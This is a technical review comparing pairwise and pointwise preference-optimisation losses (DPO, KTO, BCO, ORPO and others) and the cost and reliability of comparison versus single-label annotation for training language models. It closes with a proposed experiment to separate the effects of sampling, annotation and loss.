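On ShareGPT, the advantage of weighting was most noticeable at higher values of b, which doesn't fit BCO's explanation. As b approaches 1, the mix of prompts becomes the same for good and bad labels, so the weights approach 1 and the versions with and without weighting should converge. The ShareGPT result may be due to chance, since the test used 300 prompts per task, which gives each win rate a standard error of up to three points.

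The labels in this series still came from splitting pairs. To imitate more closely the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that chatbot users give, Jung and colleagues went back to UltraFeedback's original scores. They built a separate dataset from the responses of each of three chat models (two sizes of Llama 2, and GPT-3.5), so each prompt in a dataset had one response. They counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. These labels involved no comparison between responses, and difficulty affected them as it would affect real users' ratings. For instance, GPT-3.5's answers received far fewer thumbs-up on FLAN and question-answering tasks than on open conversations.

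On these datasets, BCO beat its unweighted version in all six combinations of base model and dataset. KTO did not improve StableLM on the two Llama datasets, but it did improve Mistral on them. Jung and colleagues suggest that KTO may need a strong base model to work with an uneven mix of prompts.

They also measured what each part of BCO contributed when StableLM trained on the GPT-3.5 dataset. The figures are win rates against GPT-3.5's own answers:

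| Loss | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.18% |
| With reward shift | 13.75% |
| With weighting by prompt | 14.84% |
| With both (BCO) | 16.16% |

The gains from the two techniques roughly add up, although Jung and colleagues say that the techniques help much more in combination than alone. The shift alone adds 1.57 points and the weighting alone adds 2.66, a total of 4.23. BCO, which uses both, gains 3.98.

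The benefit of weighting also depends less on the theory than expected. In principle, a developer could just as well reweight the good examples to match the bad ones. This reversed version did best on one Llama dataset but worse than no weighting on the GPT-3.5 dataset. Another version weighted examples by entropy, which is highest for prompts where the classifier gives good and bad labels about equal probability. Although this version isn't derived from the DPO loss, it beat both KTO and the unweighted method. Perhaps part of the gain comes from concentrating on prompts of medium difficulty, where a label provides more information about the response and less about the question.

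The results on the thresholded datasets don't include DPO, which cannot train on one response per prompt. They therefore show that BCO handles realistic labels better than KTO does, but not how much a developer loses by having such labels instead of comparisons. An experimenter could easily measure that loss with UltraFeedback, which has scores for several responses to each prompt. Thresholding the scores of two responses per prompt would give BCO two labels, and the same scores would give DPO an ordering whenever they differed.

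The 2025 version of the BCO paper uses more realistic data, with five-point ratings of responses to real users' queries. Its abstract reports consistent results across the models, presents the reward shift as the main technique, and no longer mentions the weighting for prompts.

### Eight losses under one protocol

KTO's experiments and BCO's disagree partly because each group tuned the methods differently. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (final version 2026) was designed to remove that source of disagreement. It compares four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four that it classes as pointwise (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). Every model goes through SFT first. In the main experiments, the researchers generally tried at least six values of β and up to four learning rates for each method, then compared the best results. The experiments took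 about 651 A100 GPU-days.

The difference between the two groups depended on the model and the task. On the simple task of summarising Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons with reference summaries. APO-Zero scored highest at 92.6% and DPO scored 91.2%, but with 500 test posts a gap that small could easily be chance. The two groups also showed no clear separation when the same model was trained on UltraFeedback.

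With 8 billion parameters, the groups separated completely. These are the win rates on ArenaHard, where the SFT model scored 2.6%:

| Pairwise loss | Win rate | Pointwise loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | APO-Zero | 17.3% |
| ORPO | 20.9% | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
| IPO | 19.1% | NCA | 15.1% |
| DPO | 19.0% | ASFT | 13.5% |

Every pairwise method beat every pointwise method, here and on AlpacaEval, and the same separation appeared with Mistral-7B. If the grouping is irrelevant, the chance of a perfect separation in the predicted direction is 1 in 70, or 0.014, because there are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. Every metric for the 8-billion-parameter model gave this value. The separation also held when each method's three best settings were averaged. On mathematics problems with checkable answers, pairwise methods matched or exceeded pointwise ones with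 Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The difference between individual methods can be small. APO-Zero, which is equivalent to KTO without a reference point, is 1.7 points behind DPO on ArenaHard, and each score has an uncertainty of nearly two points either way. The groups also differ in ways other than pairing. Cal-DPO, for example, has a pairwise term like DPO's, plus two penalties that pull the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses towards fixed targets.

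ORPO and ASFT make the cleanest comparison, because they use the same score for a response. The score is the log-odds of the response, log[π/(1 − π)], computed from its length-adjusted probability. Writing o_w and o_l for the scores of the two responses, multiplied by β, the losses are

ORPO: −log σ(o_w − o_l)

ASFT: −log σ(o_w) − log σ(−o_l)

These are the two sides of BCO's inequality, with a different score replacing the implicit reward. ORPO's 7.4-point advantage on ArenaHard is the best evidence in these experiments that a pairwise loss can extract more from the same comparisons.

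Tuning strongly affected even this comparison. ASFT and ORPO originally had no β, which amounts to fixing it at 1. On the summarisation task, tuning β raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4. ORPO's lead was 3 points after tuning but would have been about 39 without it. An experiment that used the same β for both methods could therefore have found a large advantage for pairwise training that was mostly due to a badly chosen β.

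### The level of a prompt's scores

The study attributes the remaining gap to a prompt-specific bias, which is the average score that a model gives to the responses for each prompt. Unlike a pairwise loss, a pointwise loss depends on this average, because it pushes the scores of preferred responses above zero and those of rejected responses below zero.

For example, suppose the preferred response has an implicit reward of −1 and the rejected one −3, so the pair is already in the right order with a gap of 2. DPO pushes the two rewards apart with a force of 0.12 on each, where force means the size of the loss's slope. Pointwise cross-entropy pushes the preferred reward up with a force of 0.73, because −1 is on the wrong side of zero, and the rejected one down with a force of 0.05.

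When a pair is in the wrong order, with −0.5 for the preferred response and 0.5 for the rejected one, DPO pushes each with a force of 0.73, six times as hard as before. Cross-entropy pushes each with a force of 0.62, less than it applied to the preferred response in the pair that was already in order. Some of the training with a pointwise loss therefore goes to moving levels instead of correcting mistakes in the ranking.

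According to the study, whether this matters depends on the model's capacity. If the task is easy for the model, it can adjust the levels and still learn the ranking. If the task is too hard, it fails at the difficult rankings under either loss. The choice of loss makes a visible difference only in between, which would explain why the gap appears at 7 and 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback but not with the smaller model or the simpler task. This account fits the results, but it would fit many others too, because only the results show which tasks are intermediate. If it is right, the gap on UltraFeedback should close again with a sufficiently capable model. The instruction-following experiments stop at 8 billion parameters, so they cannot test this.

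This bias is also different from the prompt difficulty that affects people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The pointwise loss adjusts the level of the model's own scores. The study thus identifies a drawback of pointwise training that exists even when the annotation has removed all differences in difficulty, and real single labels would add the distortion from difficulty.

None of the four pointwise losses has a movable zero point. KTO's reference point and BCO's reward shift are both meant to move it, and in BCO's experiments the shift recovered most or all of DPO's advantage over plain cross-entropy. A shared shift would help if the levels were wrong in the same direction on most prompts, but not where they varied from prompt to prompt. In the calculation above, shifting the zero to −2 makes the pointwise forces equal, at 0.27 each. KTO's reference point made almost no difference to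 the AlpacaEval score in the Zephyr experiment. Until someone runs KTO and BCO under the same protocol, the pairwise advantage is established only for pointwise losses with a fixed zero.

The study does not settle whether removing the bias is worthwhile in itself. Removing it does not help order responses to the same prompt. But DPO can lower the probability of both responses as long as the gap between them widens, and a loss that keeps preferred responses above a fixed level discourages this.

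### Classifiers as reward models

Developers can make the same choice when they train a separate reward model. The usual method fits the Bradley–Terry formula to comparisons. The alternative is to split each comparison into two labeled responses and train an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers, using its logit as the reward. Sun and colleagues proposed such classifiers, arguing that a reward model used to pick the best response only has to rank responses in the right order. They also proposed comparing answers to different prompts.

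If each response is compared with opponents drawn at random from the same set, the classifier ranks the responses correctly under the Bradley–Terry model, because a response with a higher reward wins more often. But it can distort the gaps between rewards. Suppose a prompt has three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 5, and annotators compare every pair equally often. The responses win 14%, 37% and 99% of their comparisons, and the log-odds of those rates are −1.83, −0.51 and 4.38. The classifier's gaps are therefore 1.32 and 4.90 instead of 1 and 4. This wouldn't affect a developer who samples 500 answers and keeps the best, since the order is the same. But a developer who uses the rewards for reinforcement learning would get a policy further from the reference than β was meant to allow.

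Such a classifier doesn't recover the absolute quality that real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings record, either. A logit of 4.38 means that the response usually beats the others for its prompt, but a mediocre answer to a very hard question might do that too.

The results can be sorted by the kind of pairing each experiment changed. "Kept pairs" means that both responses to each prompt stayed in the training data.

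| What changed | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss only; kept pairs | KTO against DPO, Zephyr on UltraFeedback | 53.5 against 40.0 on GSM8K |
| Loss only; kept pairs | KTO against DPO, Mistral on OpenAssistant | 65.2% against 60.0%, judged by GPT-4 |
| Loss only; kept pairs | KTO against DPO, Anthropic-HH | KTO gained about half as much |
| Loss only; kept pairs | Cross-entropy with reward shift against DPO | Roughly level |
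| Loss only; kept pairs | ASFT against ORPO, Llama with 8 billion parameters | 13.5% against 20.9% on ArenaHard |
| Loss, and partners removed after annotation | KTO with one response per prompt against DPO | 50.0 against 40.0 on GSM8K; level on OpenAssistant |
| Loss, and most good responses removed | KTO against DPO, Llama-7B | KTO ahead with 90% of good responses gone |
| Mix of prompts behind good and bad labels | KTO and BCO on ShareGPT and FLAN | KTO fell below the SFT model on FLAN; BCO did not |
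| Sampling, annotation and loss | KTO and BCO on thresholded scores | BCO ahead of its unweighted version; no DPO result |

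## Comparisons of annotation formats at equal budget

Experiments that split comparisons into labels use data that someone has already paid for. A developer who has not yet hired annotators needs studies that collect each format separately with the same budget. The results of those studies can depend on how the budget is measured.

### What counts as an equal budget

A study can define an equal budget by the number of judgements, the number of responses read, the annotators' time or the money spent. If it collects 1,000 comparisons and 1,000 single labels, the number of judgements is equal, but annotators read 2,000 responses for the comparisons and only 1,000 for the labels. To equalise the reading, the study would need 2,000 labels for the 1,000 comparisons.

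This choice can reverse the verdict. Take the earlier case of two responses 2s apart, with a steady approval threshold halfway between them, where s is the standard deviation of an annotator's error in perceiving a reward. The Fisher information of each format then gives these standard errors for the estimated gap:

| Data | Responses read | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 comparisons | 2,000 | 0.082s |
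| 1,000 labels | 1,000 | 0.095s |
| 2,000 labels | 2,000 | 0.068s |

Comparisons are more precise at equal numbers of judgements, and labels are more precise at equal reading.

In this example, comparisons give more precision per hour if each takes less than about 1.36 times as long as a label. Suppose the prompt takes half a minute to read and each response takes a minute. A comparison then takes 2.5 minutes and a label 1.5, a ratio of 1.67, so labels give more precision per hour. If the prompt includes a contract and takes ten minutes to read, the times are 12 and 11 minutes, and comparisons give more. That advantage disappears if one annotator labels both responses in the same sitting, because this also takes 12 minutes and yields two labels.

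A budget measured in money includes costs that annotators' time leaves out, such as generating the responses and checking the work. The cost also depends on who gives the judgements. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from chatbot users cost the developer almost nothing, however long the users spend reading. The cost of a language model judge depends on the amount of text, and a careful developer runs each comparison twice, once in each order, because the judge may favour whichever response comes first.

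### Consistency of the judgements

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compares two ways to score how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases are. Both formats received the same number of annotations, about 64,000, or 20 per term. In one, crowd workers rated each term on a nine-point scale. In the other, called best–worst scaling, workers saw four terms at once and picked the most positive and the most negative, which settles the order of five of the six possible pairs.

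To measure reliability, Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeatedly divided the annotations into random halves, scored the terms from each half, and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The difference looks small, but best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with less than a third as many annotations. The number of terms that workers had to read gives a different picture. These are the amounts per term, in each half of the data, that produced a correlation of 0.95:

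| What is counted | Best–worst scaling | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations | 3 | 10 |
| Choices made | 6 | 10 |
| Terms read | 12 | 10 |

For single words, which take almost no time to read, the number of choices is probably a better measure of annotators' effort. For chatbot answers of several hundred words, the amount of reading would matter more, and ratings required slightly less reading.

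The ratings also drifted, as Thurstone would have expected. When workers rated the same term twice, their answers differed 37% of the time, and more often as the time between ratings grew. Ratings did worst on positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation between halves was 0.17, compared with 0.79 for best–worst scaling. These phrases probably lie close together on the scale, so ordering them resembles ordering two responses that would both get a thumbs-up. However, the study has no equivalent of prompt difficulty, because workers answered the same question about every term.

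*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) found no such advantage for comparisons. The study used 400 pairs of English translations of German sentences from TED talks, each pair from two versions of a translation system. Sixteen students rated the translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and fourteen others chose between the two translations in a pair or recorded no preference. Including repeats to test consistency, one group had 1,000 translations to rate and the other had 500 pairs to compare, so each person had the same amount to read.

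They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

| Agreement | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between participants | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between participants, each person's ratings standardised | 0.28 | – |
| Within participants, on repeated items | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between participants, after removing inconsistent ones | 0.51 | 0.39 |
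| Between participants, after removing contested items | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Participants who compared translations were more consistent with themselves than those who rated them, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). Standardising the ratings, which puts strict and lenient participants on the same scale, raised agreement between participants. In the last two rows, which also use standardised ratings, which format is more reliable depends on how the data are filtered. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), a later discussion of this study, cites only 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons as evidence that ratings are more reliable. Those figures come from the eight most consistent raters and the five most consistent comparers. Removing contested items instead of inconsistent participants makes comparisons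 slightly more reliable.

The two formats can show equal agreement without being equally good at ordering responses. Two people can agree on ratings because both notice that a hard sentence has produced two bad translations. That agreement raises α for ratings but doesn't help to choose between the translations. When people instead compare two translations of the same sentence, they can agree only about the difference between them.

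### Recovering a known order

Annotators may agree and still be wrong, so Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, used answers with an intended order of quality. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers to each of 30 tasks from commercial legal practice. For each task, a practising lawyer either scored three answers, one of each quality, against an expert's checklist or compared them in all three possible pairs. The 51 lawyers contributed 1,539 scores and 1,530 comparisons.

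Lawyers who compared two answers chose the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. That answer received the higher checklist score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The median time was 1.9 minutes per comparison and 4.7 minutes per checklist score. Comparisons therefore did better for the same number of judgements, and by a wider margin for the same amount of time.

The difference in speed doesn't carry over to single labels, because a thumbs-up would take much less time than a checklist. The reason for the checklist's poor accuracy is more relevant, since each criterion resembles a small single label. On about three-quarters of the criteria, answers of different intended quality received the same points.

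Length complicates the result, because the better answers also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues rewrote the worse answer in some pairs to reverse which was longer, then collected another 300 comparisons. Assuming that being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it, they associate about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance with length. Without that share, accuracy would be about 56%, close to the checklist's 54.2%. This adjustment may be unfair to comparisons, since a thorough legal answer often has to be longer, and length may have influenced the checklist scores too.

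Yang and colleagues also tried eight language models as judges, and all eight recovered the intended order more often by comparing answers than by scoring them. GPT-5.4's scores were less accurate than its comparisons partly because the checklist's deductions for faults cancelled the extra points that better answers earned. Its scores became much more accurate without the deductions. In an earlier check, GPT-5.4 had already told the quality levels apart by comparing answers, so its later success at comparing them is less surprising.

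### Whether the formats agree with each other

Both label models assume that comparisons and single judgements reflect the same reward. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether people rank answers the same way in both formats. They generated answers to instructions with Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowd workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared pairs of answers and could call the two equal. The order implied by the ratings differed from the comparison on 59.4% of 500 pairs. When GPT-3.5-Turbo made both kinds of judgement, they differed on 58% of 42,000 pairs.

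These figures overstate the conflict between the formats, because they count a tie in one format and a preference in the other as a disagreement. Among human annotators, such cases make up 45% of all pairs. The two formats produced opposite preferences on only 14% of pairs, and when both produced a preference, it was for the same answer about two-thirds of the time.

Ordinary disagreement between annotators could explain much of the rest. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one worker's comparison matched the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%, compared with 63.1% between the two formats under the same scoring rule. Some real difference between the formats may remain, since the 63.1% figure compares judgments pooled from three workers per format, which should be more consistent than one person's.

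The workers' explanations suggest what that difference might be. In one case, workers who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while workers who rated the answers separately marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. If being asked to compare rather than rate changes which qualities annotators care about, the two formats measure different rewards, and more data will not make their results agree.

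Seeing two answers together may have a similar effect even when the question stays the same. When Bansal and colleagues had annotators rate both answers side by side, the ratings ordered the answers differently than separate ratings did in 58% of 500 pairs. Ties probably inflate this figure too, but it is still a reason to separate the effect of the question from the effect of the display, since annotators who see both answers can implicitly compare them while rating each one.

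### What models learn from each format

Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model on the ratings, using regression, and another on the comparisons, using a Bradley–Terry model. They tested how well each model's scores for 1,314 new translations tracked the amount of editing the translations needed to match a human reference. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.22 for the ratings model and 0.13 for the comparisons model. Models trained on judgements simulated from an automatic quality score gave 0.26 and 0.13, so human error can't be the main reason for the gap.

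The test probably favours ratings. It ranks all the translations together, so a model scores better if it can predict which sentences are hard to translate. Sentence difficulty is a prompt-level offset, which cancels in comparisons and does not affect the target policy.

Training the translation system is a better test, and the gap there was smaller. Averaged over three runs, BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the ratings model and to 27.8 with the comparisons model. Kreutzer and colleagues report that the difference between the two models is statistically significant. But they averaged standardised five-point ratings over many people, which preserves much more detail than one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Both reward models also learned largely from other data, since about 80% of their training batches contained translations with automatic scores.

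Kreutzer and colleagues also describe an earlier attempt to learn from cheap feedback, in the form of 148,000 star ratings that users of an online shop had given to about 70,000 translated product titles. Training failed, although similar methods had worked with simulated feedback, and they attribute the failure to unreliable ratings. In contrast, careful judgements of just 800 translations produced an improvement. Whether developers can make up for weaker labels by collecting more of them therefore depends on who gives the labels and how carefully.

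Bansal and colleagues found an advantage for comparisons, but only under one kind of evaluation. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. People then judged the chosen answers to 553 new instructions against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. This table shows how many points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate:

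| Reward model's training data | Evaluation by comparison | Evaluation by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

The model trained on comparisons had a win rate 5.9 points higher than the model trained on ratings when people evaluated answers by comparing them, but 0.7 points lower when they evaluated by rating. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a 95% margin of error of about four points, so the 0.7-point difference is negligible and even the 5.9-point difference is uncertain. The same pattern appeared when Bansal and colleagues turned the ratings into pairs before training, which suggests that the kind of judgement matters here, not just the loss.

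Bansal and colleagues had about as many usable comparisons as ratings, but the comparisons cost four times as much. They spent $150 on 24,600 ratings and $600 on 46,500 comparisons, each of which GPT-3.5-Turbo judged in both orders. They discarded ties, nearly half of the comparisons, before training. For $150, they would have had only about 6,000 usable comparisons, and the experiment doesn't show whether those would have been enough to keep the lead.

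None of these studies trains language models on comparisons and thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels collected separately at equal cost. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) holds the training-data budget fixed, but divides it between example answers and preference data. With fewer than 1,000 annotated examples, spending everything on example answers worked best. With larger budgets, a mixture did better, often with a larger share for preference data as the budget grew. A developer with little money may therefore do better to buy example answers first, rather than comparisons or thumbs labels.

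### Buying a mixture

In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) derive a rule for dividing a budget between labels and paired comparisons. A label here is the true answer for an item, such as the result of a full investigation into a social media post, rather than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Two AI models have already guessed that answer at no cost. For a price of 1, an annotator says which guess is closer to the truth. For a higher price ρ, the annotator finds the truth, which also settles which guess was closer. The aim is to estimate a population quantity, such as a regression coefficient, as precisely as possible.

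If the developer chooses items at random, the best allocation includes some comparisons whenever

ρ > (e₁ − e₃) / (e₂ − e₃)

e₁ measures how informative an item is about the target quantity when the developer has the truth, e₂ when the developer has only the comparison, and e₃ when the developer has only the two free guesses. Suppose they are 10, 4 and 2. The truth then adds 8 to what the guesses already provide, and a comparison adds 2. If the truth costs more than four times as much as a comparison, the developer should buy some comparisons. This rule assumes that the developer can estimate e₁, e₂ and e₃ accurately.

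Comparisons alone are not enough in this setting if the true labels contain relevant information that comparisons lack. For example, if the guesses are 10 and 14, a comparison shows only whether the true value is above or below 12. Dong and colleagues prove that the variance of their estimate grows without limit as the share of true labels falls to zero.

Dong and colleagues tested their method, which can use both true labels and comparisons, on simulated regressions and on 5,512 online requests with human politeness scores. In the second test, they estimated how politeness relates to hedges such as "maybe" and "I think", using guesses from GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model. They set the price of a true label at 20 to 200 times that of a comparison. Their method gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on true labels, and the intervals contained the correct value about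 as often as they should. But because they chose the prices and computed the comparisons from the human scores, the experiment doesn't measure what people's comparisons cost or the errors people make when comparing.

The rule doesn't apply to thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings because two thumbs-up don't reveal which response is better, whereas a true label always reveals which guess was closer. The general approach could still help. A developer could run a small pilot to estimate how much each format improves the model per dollar, then buy one format or both.

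### A decisive experiment

An experiment could separate the effects of sampling, annotation and loss by collecting both formats on the same responses. Suppose two models each generate one response to each of 10,000 prompts. For every prompt, one annotator compares the two responses and other annotators label each response alone. Every annotator uses both formats, but on different prompts, so that nobody judges a response they have already seen.

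Because the labels don't come from comparisons, the researchers can discard one label from a pair and be left with a genuine single label. They can therefore build several training sets from the same judgements. Each set below involves reading 10,000 responses:

| Training data | Prompts | Judgements | Pairwise loss | Pointwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5,000 | 5,000 | Yes | After splitting |
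| Labels on both responses | 5,000 | 10,000 | On discordant labels | Yes |
| Labels on one response | 10,000 | 10,000 | No | Yes |
| Comparisons across prompts | 10,000 | 5,000 | With an offset for each prompt | After splitting |

The cross-prompt comparisons, which Sun and colleagues proposed, would need a separate round of annotation. Without that round, the annotators would read 40,000 responses in total. This would cost about $12,000 at a minute per response and the $18 an hour that Bansal and colleagues paid, not counting the time spent reading prompts.

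The researchers would record the time and cost of every judgement, then train models on increasing amounts of each dataset. Plotting the results against the number of judgements, the amount of text read, time and money would show whether the better format changes with the budget. They would also need to tune β and the learning rate separately for each loss, since shared settings can determine which does better. For the final evaluation, new annotators should both compare and rate the models' answers, and some tasks should have answers that a program can check. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 53% win rate between two trained models at the 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 2,200 direct comparisons.

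To test the effect of prompt difficulty, the researchers should choose the single response in two ways. In one version, they pick it at random. In the other, they keep one model's responses mostly on hard prompts and the other model's mostly on easy ones, a pattern that a chatbot's own behavior might produce. Random selection alone would remove the confounding that worries defenders of comparisons, so it could make labels look more reliable than they are in real use.

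If asking annotators to compare responses provides information that labels lack, DPO on comparisons should outperform DPO on discordant labels from the same prompts, even with equal annotator time. The gap should be widest on prompts where annotators approve nearly every answer or almost none. Under the threshold model, the gap should narrow as labels accumulate, but if annotators are perfectly consistent, it would remain for responses that get the same label.

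If Ethayarajh and colleagues are right, KTO or another pointwise method, trained on labels for one response per prompt, will match DPO trained on comparisons that cost the same. For chatbot feedback, the match would have to hold when the two models' responses come from prompts of different difficulty. If it holds only under random selection, the developer needs either a second response to each prompt or a method that learns the offset. Suppose a pairwise loss beats a pointwise one by a similar margin on comparisons and on paired labels, and changing the question annotators answer makes little difference. Then the advantage comes from the loss, and developers could keep the cheaper form of annotation.
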